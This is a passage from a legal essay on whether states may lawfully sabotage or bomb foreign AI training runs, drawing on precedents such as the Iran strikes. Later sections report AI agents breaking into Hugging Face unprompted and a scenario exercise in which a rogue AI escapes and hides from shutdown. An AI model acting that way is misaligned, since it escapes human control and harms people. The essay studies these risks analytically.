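Stuxnet is even weaker evidence. The worm probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz by making them spin at damaging speeds. Many analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has formally admitted it. Iran acknowledged some damage in 2010 but did not claim to have suffered an armed attack. The first Tallinn Manual records agreement among its experts that the operation was a use of force, and some of them thought it was also an armed attack.

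The International Law Commission noted in 2018 that confidential conduct can hardly contribute to customary law until other states learn of it. Even then, a state that denies an act expresses no view on whether it was lawful. Strategists who favour covert sabotage of AI projects can therefore cite Stuxnet as proof that a government may go unpunished for sabotage, but not that it has a legal right to carry it out.

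### The letters of June 2025

The strikes on Iran are much more useful evidence, because both attackers gave the UN Security Council their justifications. In early 2025 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran could turn its enriched uranium into bomb material within days. They also judged that Iran was at least a year from fitting a warhead to a missile and had not decided to build a weapon. On 12 June the IAEA's governing board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again in Oman on 15 June.

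Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, hitting nuclear facilities, missile sites, military commanders and nuclear scientists, and Iran replied with missiles. On 22 June American bombers and submarines struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and a ceasefire followed within two days. Israel had a better case than in 1981 in two respects. Iran had just failed to satisfy its inspectors, which Iraq had managed to do before the Osirak strike. Iran had also fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in April and October 2024, whereas in 1981 Israel had not claimed to be responding to an Iraqi attack.

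Danon and Sa'ar (2025), in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, told the Council that the operation was a last resort against an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. They cited Iran's plan to produce 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years, the attacks of 2024, Iran's support for armed groups around Israel, its leaders' threats to destroy the country, and secret intelligence that it had accelerated its weapons work. They also referred to an "ongoing armed conflict", which suggests the different argument that Israel was continuing a war rather than starting one. They did not mention Article 51.

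In its letter to the Security Council, Israel described its strike on Iran as "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". The last-chance reading of imminence requires that the defender be about to lose its last chance to stop an *attack*. Israel wrote of a last chance to stop Iran from getting a weapon, which is closer to what it had argued about Osirak. Elsewhere in the letter it also claimed to be averting imminent Iranian attacks, so it gave the Council two justifications and did not choose between them.

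The U.S. Mission to the United Nations (2025) stated the legal basis more clearly on 27 June, when it reported that the United States had acted in collective self-defence, on behalf of Israel, by destroying Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. It asked the Security Council to consider the nuclear threat in light of "more than four decades" of Iranian attacks on the United States and others. It added that peaceful measures "were exhausted" and that it would be catastrophically dangerous to assume Iran would not use a nuclear device.

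Jeane Kirkpatrick had faulted Israel in 1981 for not exhausting peaceful means, so the mention of diplomacy was consistent with the old American position. The rest was harder to reconcile with it. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), by a lawyer who had helped draft such letters for the United States, quotes a broader American view of Osirak, that a state's military capacity to destroy another "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis" for defensive force. In 2025 Washington therefore had to show more than Iran's capacity, and it relied on the past attacks to do so.

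### How did other states react in 2025?

The Council met on 13 June, and several members called Israel's attack a violation of the Charter. None endorsed it, according to Xu (2025) in *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain*. When the Council met again after the American strikes, speakers from Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that the strikes were lawful, and only Israel clearly supported them. Sierra Leone had also rejected Israel's claim of self-defence in 1981. The Council adopted no resolution, and the United States could have vetoed any that criticised it.

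Large groups of states were blunter. The 120-member Non-Aligned Movement denounced Israel's attack as unprovoked, and the 57-member Organization of Islamic Cooperation called it a flagrant violation of the Charter. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, which includes China and Russia, also condemned it, although India said it had taken no part in the discussions. A joint statement does not prove that every member has considered the law, but these groups include well over half the world's governments, so it is very hard to claim that states silently accepted the strikes.

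Western governments mostly avoided the legal question. G7 leaders affirmed that Israel had a right to defend itself but did not say that this operation fell within that right. Britain told the Council that Iran's programme was a serious threat, that the United States had acted "to alleviate that threat", and that Britain had not taken part. In 1981 Britain had said that there was no instant or overwhelming necessity for the Osirak raid. Its silence about necessity in 2025 was probably deliberate, because a government that thinks its closest ally has acted lawfully has good reason to say so.

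### A new attack or an old war?

Most lawyers who wrote about the strikes thought they were unlawful. Marko Milanovic, a specialist in international law, concluded within hours that Israel's attack was almost certainly illegal. He accepts that a state may act against an imminent attack, but he saw no evidence that Iran was about to launch one. In his view, Israel attacked a programme to build weapons that Iran might later use against it, and international law has rejected preventive self-defence of that kind.

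A group of scholars went further in an open petition, Völkerrechtsblog's *Striking Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2025). They argued that Article 51 requires an actual armed attack and that Israel would have failed the Caroline test anyway. The signatories included Olivier Corten, a leading Belgian authority on the use of force, and a former Iranian representative to the IAEA. They cited Resolution 487 against both countries. They also objected to President Trump's remark that he had given Iran 60 days' warning to make a deal, which they considered an unlawful threat of force. That objection also applies to MAIM.

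Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, two Israeli law professors, offered a different defence in *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (Just Security, 2025). They agreed with Milanovic that international law gives no right of preventive self-defence, and accepted that this was why the Council had condemned the Osirak raid. But they argued that Israel and Iran were already fighting. Armed groups that Iran had built up around Israel had been attacking it for 20 months, Iran itself had struck Israel twice in 2024, and Iran's leaders were threatening to do so again. If all this was one conflict, Israel did not have to justify each new operation separately.

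Milanovic replied that Israel's leaders had described their purpose as stopping Iran from using nuclear weapons in future, so lawyers had no reason to look for a different one. He also doubted that an occasional missile from Hezbollah or the Houthis could make it necessary and proportionate to bomb nuclear facilities and kill the military leadership. Cohen and Shany recognised that proportionality was the harder question. They answered that a state already at war need not ignore a sudden increase in the danger from its enemy, and may act against an escalation earlier than it could against a first attack.

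That rule is reasonable while fighting continues, but less convincing when the two sides have barely exchanged fire for months. Schmitt thought that Israel and Iran had long been "at war", but he would still require a fresh justification for a significant shift, such as bombing nuclear sites after a relative lull. His position seems the most sensible of the three, because otherwise a country that had been attacked once could respond at any later time and on any scale it chose.

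Nicholas Tsagourias, a law professor at the University of Sheffield, was one of the few to find that Israel had met the test of imminence. In *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (Articles of War, 2025), he relied on the scale of a nuclear attack, Iran's record and threats, and a statement in April by Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, that Iran was "months, not years" from a weapon. But Iran could have a weapon without having decided to use it, and Grossi also said on 17 June that his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

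Tsagourias draws his flexible definition of imminence from Britain, Australia and the United States, and argues that lawyers should not dismiss their view merely because other states have not set out their own. But the members of the Non-Aligned Movement have set out theirs. They have long read Article 51 restrictively, and they repeated their objection on the day Israel attacked.

The 2025 strikes also damaged the inspections that had exposed Iran's failings. Xu reports that by September inspectors still could not account for about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and that the US government thought the strikes had set the programme back by only months. In 1981 the Security Council called the Osirak raid a serious threat to the safeguards system, and the aftermath of the 2025 strikes supports that concern more strongly than the aftermath of the raid did.

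### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and struck missile sites, nuclear facilities and the navy. Two days earlier American and Iranian negotiators had ended a round of talks in Geneva and agreed to continue, according to the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*. President Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, spoke of removing the Iranian government, which goes far beyond destroying a weapons programme.

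Both attackers wrote to the Council on 10 March and invoked Article 51. In the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Michael Waltz called the war "the latest stage" of a conflict that he said began before the previous letter. He wrote that any analysis of imminence had to account for decades of Iranian conduct, beginning with the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. He also named purposes that have little to do with nuclear weapons, such as protecting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

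The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, gave the fullest American argument on 21 April. The department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) states that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". Rubinstein argued instead that Iran had started an armed conflict through years of attacks, that the ceasefire of June 2025 had only paused it, and that a state in an ongoing conflict need not show again that force is necessary and proportionate. He took this last principle from a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, a predecessor, who had been discussing armed groups such as Islamic State, and extended it to wars between states.

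The lawyer who criticised the American letter in Just Security thinks this confuses two bodies of law. The existence of an armed conflict determines which rules govern the fighting, not who was entitled to start or resume it. Russia had been in an armed conflict with Ukraine since 2014, but no one outside Russia and its allies thinks this made its 2022 invasion lawful. The American defence secretary had also announced in June 2025 that the strikes had produced a ceasefire agreement and "the end of the 12-day war".

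In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), Cohen and Shany found the 2026 attack harder to defend than the earlier one, because ceasefires had sharply reduced the fighting and the 2025 bombing had set back Iran's nuclear programme, making the threat less imminent. Israel seems to have claimed a second "last window of opportunity" less than nine months after the first. Schmitt, who had found arguments on both sides in 2025, saw no similar justification this time. In Just Security's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026), more than a hundred American-based experts called the attack a clear violation of the UN Charter.

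### Support without a legal argument

American allies reacted more favourably than the lawyers did. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from Canada and Australia supporting the United States in "acting to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon". Britain, France and Germany said in a joint statement that they had not taken part, but did not call the attack unlawful. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, thought that classifying events under international law would have "relatively little effect". Belgium's foreign minister admitted that the operation did not comply with the rules, but called it justified for global security.

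Other governments did object on legal grounds. Spain was the first member of the European Union to speak strongly against the war. Italy also rejected its legality, and France criticised it too, though it blamed Iran for the wider escalation. China and Russia condemned the attack, while the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's retaliation. Britain, like Spain, at first restricted its military cooperation with the United States, which suggests that British officials had legal doubts they preferred not to state publicly.

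The Council condemned only one party to the war, Iran, which had responded to the attack by firing on its neighbours. On 11 March, the Council called Iran's attacks on its neighbours a breach of international law by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining.

Mishra (2026), in *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*, reports that a Russian draft urging all parties to stop fighting then failed. It won four votes and needed nine, so it would have failed even without the American veto. The text named no party and did not address whether the American and Israeli attack was lawful. Latvia agreed with the draft's principles but voted against it because its sponsor, Russia, had invaded Ukraine. The vote is therefore poor evidence of what members thought about self-defence.

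In April, China and Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution on security in the Strait of Hormuz that had won 11 votes, according to UN News' *Security Council* (2026). By then each side could block the other in the Council, and a ceasefire negotiated outside it paused the war on 8 April.

Cohen and Shany suggest two reasons why so many governments tolerated an attack that most lawyers thought illegal. Some governments may have regarded it as "illegal but legitimate", a phrase from the debate over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. Iran had killed many thousands of protesters in January 2026 and had lost most of its remaining sympathy abroad. Other governments may have been returning to the old right of self-preservation, under which a state could do whatever its survival required. Cohen and Shany call that idea highly problematic because any state could abuse it. But they think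 lawyers should take seriously the frustration behind it, especially when the Council fails to deal with a threat to a state's existence.

The reply in Just Security is that neither attacker was trying to improve the law. They did not seek approval from the Security Council or the General Assembly, or propose a doctrine that other states could use, against them or anyone else. Supportive allies may simply have been afraid of President Trump or pleased with the likely result. This is the stronger account of what happened, although critics could fairly say that states rarely announce a new rule as clearly as this account requires.

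### Does this amount to a new right?

A government could build a case for a new right from these events. States have attacked nuclear programmes repeatedly over nearly twenty years, and the Security Council has not repeated its 1981 condemnation. Several Western governments that condemned the Osirak raid have stopped publicly applying the same standard. Australia and Canada have approved of force because it aims to keep a hostile state from getting a nuclear weapon, not because it responds to any attack. Davit Khachatryan, writing for the Center for International Policy, fears that such statements support a theory with no limiting principle, since any powerful state could apply it to a neighbour's future capabilities.

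His warning is justified, but the case for a new right fails the test in the *Nicaragua* judgment. Israel and the United States both said they were acting in self-defence against a country that had already attacked them or was about to. Under the Court's reasoning, they confirmed the existing rule by appealing to what they considered exceptions within it. Even scholars who defend the strikes mostly base their arguments on imminence or the ongoing conflict. An essay published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law notes that supporters and opponents of the 2025 strikes agree that they should be judged by international law.

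The memorandum comes closest to claiming a new right in a footnote, where Rubinstein wrote that a state need not wait until a "self-avowedly hostile actor" has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack may come before that actor obtains the weapon. If the United States relied on that sentence alone and most other states agreed, the law would begin to change. So far, neither has happened. The memorandum relies on past attacks, and The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades* reports that the department put it online without sending it to the media, which suggests that it was not meant to announce a new rule.

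Opposition is also too widespread for a new customary rule to have formed. The states most likely to be targets of such strikes have objected most firmly, and the Court regards their practice as important. According to Middle East Eye, Milanovic still finds that virtually all states and legal experts reject preventive self-defence. The Osirak precedent therefore remains good law on the point that mattered most in 1981, that a state may not destroy a programme merely because it could become dangerous.

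Later strikes have weakened the expectation that the Security Council will condemn an attack like the one on Osirak. In 1981 the United States could condemn an ally because it had not taken part in the raid. In 2025 and 2026 it was one of the attackers and held a veto, and the target had few supporters. A government that fears only a hostile resolution now has less reason for caution than it had forty years ago, provided that it is a permanent member or is protected by one. This makes breaking the rule less risky without changing the rule itself, though the rule could eventually change if allies keep approving such attacks and stop mentioning the law at all.

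### What if there had been no earlier attacks?

Almost every argument for the strikes on Iran depended on Iran's past conduct. Israel could cite the missiles Iran fired at it in 2024 and the armed groups Iran supplied. The United States listed the seizure of its embassy, the 1983 bombing of its marines in Lebanon, roadside bombs in Iraq and more than a hundred attacks on its forces between 2021 and 2024. Critics deny that this history justified the strikes. Without it, though, neither government could have argued that it was continuing a war, and both would have had far less evidence to offer about Iran's intentions.

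A state worried about another country's AI training might have no such history to cite. China and the United States accuse each other of spying and of breaking into computer networks, but neither has bombed the other's territory, supplied weapons to groups that regularly kill the other's soldiers, or declared that it aims to destroy the other. If one of them bombed a data centre in the other, it could not rely on the State Department's argument. It would have to defend the proposition in Rubinstein's footnote, applied to AI instead of nuclear weapons, and it could not claim that it faced a "self-avowedly hostile actor".

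The acting state would also lack anything like the IAEA's finding against Iran in June 2025. No treaty comparable to the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits AI training, so a target state could be open about its project without breaking any commitment. It might also have many allies and trading partners, who would be less tolerant of the bombing of its companies than they were of the strikes on Iran.

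Some rivals do have a history of violence. If Ukraine attacked a Russian data centre that was training military AI, it could cite Russia's continuing invasion, and South Korea could cite several armed clashes with the North. But Ukraine would already have the right to use force because of the invasion. The danger of the training would matter only in judging whether the strike was necessary and proportionate, as a tank factory's output would.

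## Could AI training count as an imminent armed attack?

To justify bombing a data centre in a country it had never fought as self-defence, a government would have to argue that the training there was an armed attack or was about to lead to one. It would need to say what the attack consisted of, who was committing it and when it would happen. This is harder to do for a training run than for a missile in flight, because training harms nobody outside the data centre while it runs, and the people in charge may not mean any harm.

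Several lawyers discuss these questions in *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), volume 107 of the US Naval War College's journal *International Law Studies*. They write mostly about armed forces using finished AI systems, so some of their arguments need adapting to apply to a system still in training.

### How serious does an attack have to be?

In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks, the gravest uses of force, from lesser ones such as a "mere frontier incident". The test is the "scale and effects" of the operation. Roscini (2026) notes in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* that the United States instead treats "use of force" and "armed attack" as the same thing.

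An attack by a superintelligent system would rarely be too small to count as an armed attack. If it killed thousands of people or blew up missile silos, every government would call it one. An operation that cut a country off from its own nuclear submarines without damaging them is a less clear case. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) finds that a growing number of states accept that cyber operations can amount to force without physical damage, if their effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. A state that could no longer command its nuclear deterrent would surely say that the effects were comparable.

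But "domination" covers much more than this. A rival might use superintelligence to invent better products, win over allies or buy up the world's mines. No government has suggested that losing to a more inventive competitor is an armed attack. Norway accepts that digital sabotage of a banking system could be a use of force, but Buchan thinks even that view is too broad.

Training has no effects abroad to measure. Buchan argues that a state that sends a military AI system into another country, or plants software that could attack its networks, does not use force until the system harms people, property or infrastructure. Some lawyers disagree, at least about sending troops. But if he is right, a state that trains a model on its own territory is even further from using force. It might be making an unlawful threat if it announced what the model was for, but a threat does not trigger the right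 of self-defence.

The *Nicaragua* judgment supports the same conclusion. The Court held that a state supplying weapons to rebels in another country may be using force unlawfully, but is not committing an armed attack. If arming people who are already fighting is not an armed attack, it is hard to see how a state could commit one by making a weapon for itself.

### Does an attack have to be intended?

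Most specialists think that a state breaches Article 2(4) only if it means to use force, but Buchan distinguishes three versions of this view. The narrowest requires the state to hit the target it was aiming at. The most common requires it to intend force against the state it hits, so a missile that strikes the wrong building in the intended country counts, but one that strays into a neutral country does not. The widest counts the stray missile too, because the state meant to use force against somebody. All three exclude a missile launched by a malfunction, and an AI that escapes its developer's control looks more like that missile than like the others.

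Buchan rejects all three versions. In his view, the test is whether the state caused the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the state's conduct and that a reasonable state would have expected it. He relies partly on China's reaction when American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because their maps were out of date. China called the bombing a blatant breach of international law "whether deliberate or not". He also cites official positions on cyber operations. Australia and New Zealand consider effects that are "intended or reasonably expected", and none of the positions he reviewed makes intention a condition.

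The embassy bombing is weak evidence, because China did not mention the ban on force and could have been complaining about a breach of the law that protects diplomats. States' positions on cyber operations are better evidence, but they concern operations that a state has chosen to launch. A more recent accident suggests that governments hesitate to call a malfunction an attack. In March 2022 an Indian missile flew into Pakistan, and India blamed a technical fault. Pakistan protested the violation of its airspace and demanded a joint investigation, but did not claim a right to strike back. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, so Pakistan might have responded differently to a deadlier accident.

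The points above concern the use of force in general. In the same volume, Katie Johnston reaches a similar view of armed attacks, arguing that the definition does not require fault or intention. The threshold is therefore the same whether a human or an AI started the violence, and whether or not either was mistaken.

International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) attributes to the International Court of Justice the view that an armed attack requires intention, citing paragraph 195 of the *Nicaragua* judgment. That overstates the case, since paragraph 195 uses the phrase "scale and effects" but does not discuss intention. Later in the judgment, the Court found it hard to classify some border raids partly because it knew so little about their "possible motivations". In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, it looked for evidence that a mine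 in the Persian Gulf had been laid with the specific intention of harming American ships. The Court has therefore treated intention as relevant, without saying that an armed attack always requires it.

Johnston and Buchan have the better policy argument, because a state under attack should not have to prove what anyone intended before it defends itself with force. But this argument helps a state already under attack much more than one that wants to act first. Before an attack there are no effects to measure, so the state has to predict them, and the best evidence that an attack is coming is usually that someone has decided to launch it.

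### Building a weapon or launching one?

The target state's government might run the project itself and one day use the system against the acting state. Roscini divides attacks that have not started into imminent and merely possible ones, and finds no legal basis for force against the merely possible ones. If a state may ever act first against an imminent attack, he would require that the attack be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else. He quotes Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, who allowed defensive war only against a danger that was "immediate and certain", not one "merely assumed".

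Most training happens too early to count as an imminent armed attack. Once a run ends, a government still has to test the system, connect it to its armed forces, choose a target and give the order, and it can stop at any of these points. A missile factory is also several decisions away from an attack. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, and neither treated the other's production of them as the start of an attack.

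A trained AI system differs from a missile in two relevant ways. First, it might be used within hours of being finished, which would leave a state considering self-defence very little warning. This makes waiting more dangerous, but it doesn't show that anyone has decided to attack. Second, developers can't be sure what a training run will produce. A missile engineer knows roughly how far the missile will fly, but an AI developer may spend months training a model that is no better at disabling submarines than the last one. Because the system may not work as a weapon, training it hardly makes an attack unavoidable.

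Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, criticises the law for covering how wars begin and how states fight them but neglecting military preparation in peacetime. He points out that the countless design choices developers make before a war may shape how armed forces fight it. This criticism is fair for AI in particular, because the decisions that made a system dangerous may be years old by the time anyone uses it. That is a reason to regulate development, but it does not give other states the right to treat development as an attack.

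Training could be the start of an attack in unusual circumstances. For example, the target state's leader might have ordered the system to disable a rival's nuclear forces as soon as it can, and engineers might have set it up to do so without a further order. No further human decision would then be needed, and the rest of the training run would resemble the Japanese fleet's voyage towards Pearl Harbor, which Yoram Dinstein uses as an example of an attack that had begun before anyone was hurt. The leader could still cancel the order, just as Japan could have recalled its fleet.

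Training might also involve real attacks. If a developer taught a model to break into military networks by letting it practise on another country's, most of the intrusions would be espionage. But if the model crashed an air defence system and people died, that country could respond to what had already happened without having to argue about imminence.

Neither example resembles the project that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to sabotage. They worry that a rival will soon be *able* to dominate everyone else, and they want states to act before the rival decides what to do with that ability.

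### Who is the attacker if the AI escapes?

In October 2026, Future of Citizenship's blog post *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* asked what international law says about using force to stop rogue AI. The UN Charter is an agreement between states, and AI systems are not parties to it. A state that wants to rely on Article 51 against an escaped system therefore has to connect the danger to someone the law can treat as an attacker.

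One possible attacker is the state that would be targeted in self-defence. If its army or intelligence agency is training the system, the training is the state's own conduct. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) proposes treating fully autonomous weapons, including those able to change their own rules of operation, much like organs of the state that fields them, which would make the state responsible for what they do. But that proposal is for weapons already in use. Much of the most advanced training also takes place in private companies, whose conduct is attributable to the state only if it instructs or controls them.

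Buchan would hold states responsible for a good deal of harm they never ordered. In one of his examples, a state plants spying software in a foreign network to copy data, and the software learns by itself to delete data or shut the network down. He thinks the state should answer for the damage if it was not reasonably confident of how the software would behave. In another example, a state plants a virus in a sealed nuclear facility, and a technician there accidentally releases it onto the internet, where it damages computers in other countries. Buchan holds the state responsible even if it took care to contain the virus, because anyone could have foreseen that it might get out.

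Both examples are an imperfect match for a government laboratory that lets a dangerous model escape, because in each the state had already sent something into another country's systems, which the laboratory has not. Buchan also states the foreseeability test in two ways. He first asks whether a reasonable state would have foreseen that the harm *would* occur in the ordinary course of events, but later finds it enough that the state would have foreseen the *potential* for force. If the chance of an escape were one in ten, the laboratory's government would be responsible under the second version and perhaps not under the first.

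States have not treated earlier disasters as armed attacks. The Soviet Union ran the Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in 1986 and spread fallout over much of Europe. The reactor's design had known flaws, so a court might well have called the accident foreseeable. Yet no government described it as an armed attack or even brought a formal claim for compensation. Unlike fallout, an escaped AI might pick its targets and resist attempts to stop it. A country it harmed would feel attacked, but would still have trouble arguing that the state where the training took place had attacked it.

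The other candidate is the AI itself. In *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*, Gordon (2026) describes the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face as acting of their own volition. Nobody had told them to attack another company. If they had broken into a foreign hospital and switched off its ventilators, there would have been victims and damage, but no government or person would have wanted either.

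The law on armed groups is the nearest analogy, because it already deals with attackers that are not states. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) considers AI in connection with the controversial "unwilling or unable" doctrine, which some states use to justify strikes on armed groups abroad. The doctrine applies only if the group has already carried out an armed attack. After 11 September 2001, the Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence even though the hijackers belonged to al-Qaeda, not a state's forces. The International Court of Justice has been more cautious. In its 2004 opinion on the wall in Palestinian territory, it described Article 51 as covering an armed attack by one state against another.

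The doctrine might be useful once an AI had escaped. Suppose a system was cutting the power to the acting state's hospitals from servers in a country whose government refused to switch them off. The acting state would not have to prove that this government was behind the attack, only that it would not or could not stop it. No court has decided whether software can commit an armed attack with no human behind it, and other states would have to accept that it can, but the rest of the doctrine would apply quite well.

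The comparison with armed groups fits AI training badly. An armed group has members who choose targets, and its past attacks and public statements are evidence of what it will do next. A model in training has not attacked anyone, and its developer can still switch it off. A government that tolerates an armed group usually knows what the group is, whereas a government that believes its company's model is safe is not sheltering an attacker in the same sense, even if that belief is wrong. *Self-Defence as a Justification for War* observes that states have increasingly stretched both the idea of who can commit an armed attack and the idea of imminence. To justify a strike on a training run, states would have to stretch both at once, because the supposed attacker is not a person and may never attack.

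Until a system escapes, the most accurate answer is that nobody is committing an attack, however great the danger.

### What if there is no later chance?

The best argument for striking during training is that nobody may be able to act afterwards. If the finished model is as capable as the attacking state fears, it could disable that state's forces, or hide from them, within hours. Before the run ends, everything the state would need to strike may be in a few buildings whose locations are known.

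The forum post *Could a Single Rogue AI Destroy Humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington that its author took part in with well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. The AI in the exercise went conspicuously rogue, and the players responded by unplugging all the servers internationally. That took a few months, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few scattered computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else.

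The exercise shows what its players find plausible, but it isn't evidence of what an AI would do. It also gives limited support for a strike. The players took a much more drastic step than bombing one building, and it failed because the system had already escaped. A strike would have to come before that, when the evidence of danger is weakest and the developer can still say that nothing has happened.

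The acting state would need very favourable facts for this argument to succeed in law. Suppose a government laboratory is ten days from finishing a system built to find and disable nuclear submarines. Earlier versions have done this in trials. The acting state has intercepted an order from the target state's leader to use the system as soon as it is ready. It has confronted the target government, which denied everything and brought the completion date forward. Copies of the finished system will go to sites the acting state cannot find.

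That state could name its attacker, prove a decision to attack and explain why it could not wait. It would satisfy Michael Schmitt's version of the last-chance test and have a fair argument even under Roscini's stricter one, because ten days is little time to try alternatives with a government that lies about its plans. The United States and Britain could accept the claim without changing their published positions, but China and most of the Non-Aligned Movement could not, because they read Article 51 strictly.

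The case for treating AI training as an imminent armed attack is much weaker if a private company is training a system to sell it and the acting state fears the system might escape, because there is no attacker, however little time is left to act.

If the potential attacker is known but the intercepted message is only a plan, that state may not have decided to attack. General staffs draw up plans for wars that they never fight, and a paper on how to use superintelligence against a rival would be unsurprising. The acting state would have to infer a decision from hints, such as unusual secrecy or a sudden transfer of naval officers to the laboratory.

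A state might use its own AI to help judge whether an attack is imminent. Roscini explains that predictive systems look for patterns in past data to estimate how likely future events are, and become more accurate with more data. He thinks they may help identify an incoming attack, but that programmers would find it very difficult to code necessity and proportionality. There are also no data on attacks using superintelligence, because no state has ever launched one. Any percentage the system produced would therefore be a guess, and other governments would be right to give it little weight.

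Self-defence has its own requirement of necessity, and a strike could fail that too. If the acting state can stop the chips remotely, it does not need to bomb them. It also has to show that bombing would work. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model so that a fault does not erase months of progress. If a copy is stored elsewhere, a strike destroys the chips but leaves much of the work intact, and the developer can resume training when it finds new chips.

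A delay may be enough when the acting state faces a particular attack. If the target state plans to strike in ten days but then goes a year without the machines it needs, the planned attack will not happen, and the two governments have a year to talk. A delay does much less against the general danger that somebody will eventually build a system nobody can control.

### Could a strike be proportionate if it risked nuclear war?

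Suppose both states have nuclear weapons. A raid that destroyed a laboratory at night and killed few people might easily count as proportionate if nothing else followed. But the target state might believe that its nuclear forces would be attacked next, and fire them before they could be destroyed.

The law is unclear on whether a state must weigh the risk that its conventional attack will provoke a nuclear response. In the 1996 proceedings on nuclear weapons, some governments argued that a nuclear response could never be proportionate because escalation was so likely. The International Court of Justice declined to quantify that risk. It said only that states considering a nuclear response in self-defence must bear in mind the "profound risks" of these weapons. The Court was discussing states that use nuclear weapons themselves, not states whose conventional attacks provoke others to use them.

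A good reason not to hold the other side's retaliation against a defender is that any nuclear power could otherwise invade its neighbours and remove their right to resist by threatening nuclear war. Russia's nuclear weapons did not take away Ukraine's right to fight back in 2022. A state that retaliates against lawful self-defence also commits a new wrong.

That reasoning works best when an attack is already under way, because the attacker has created the danger of war. A state that strikes a training run creates much of that danger itself, to prevent something that may never happen. War and harm from the AI are then both risks, and it seems unreasonable to count only the risk from the AI.

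Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. Human extinction would kill about 8.2 billion. A strike that raised the chance of such a war by one percentage point would therefore have to lower the chance of extinction by at least about 0.6 of a point (5 ÷ 8.2) to save lives on average. If an average training run has a one-in-475 chance of killing everyone, as in the earlier example, even a strike that removed that danger completely would save lives on average only if it added less than about a one-in-290 chance of nuclear war.

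Nobody knows these probabilities, and no court would decide a case this way. A war with China, which has far fewer warheads than Russia, might kill fewer people. Someone who cares about all the future generations lost to extinction would accept a greater risk of war. But few governments could honestly say that bombing a nuclear power's most valued laboratory carried less than a one-in-290 chance of nuclear war. To justify the strike, they would need to know that this training run was far more dangerous than the average one.

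Most of the people who starved in such a war would live in countries that had neither trained the system nor bombed it. Self-defence is meant to protect the defender, and it is hard to argue that this justifies exposing India or Brazil to famine based on a forecast. The acting state could reply that the AI endangered those countries too, but this argument would be more convincing if the state had consulted them before attacking.

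The acting state can reduce the danger of war. It could hit the power supply instead of the laboratory, keep its aircraft away from missile bases, and tell the target government as the raid began what it was attacking and that no further strikes would follow. Each step makes the strike easier to defend as proportionate. These precautions would matter less if the target country had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally, but the chips in a data centre there might still belong to a company from a nuclear-armed country.

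## Could a treaty authorise such action in advance?

States could agree in a treaty when one of them may stop another's AI training, instead of stretching the law of self-defence to cover it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a full text for such a treaty. An almost identical draft accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Article XII of the paper's draft, headed "Protective Actions", would let a party use sabotage or military force to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

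The United States and China would lead the agreement, and its members would promise not to build superintelligence. They would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A technical body would do the monitoring under an Executive Council, which would at first consist of the two leading states and decide by consensus.

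### What Article XII would allow

Article XII begins with the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. It adds that self-defence may require "pre-emptive actions" because the threat from superintelligence is large and could develop quickly. A party may act if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct" forbidden activities aimed at superintelligence. The target state need not have joined the agreement.

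The Caroline formula, as lawyers now apply it, requires an armed attack to be imminent, whereas Article XII requires only that the forbidden work be imminent, however distant the harm. Article II in the book's version makes this condition even easier to meet, because it presumes that unauthorised development beyond the agreed limits aims at superintelligence. Yet DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about four times the proposed limit in training, and hardly anyone thinks it could have destroyed humanity.

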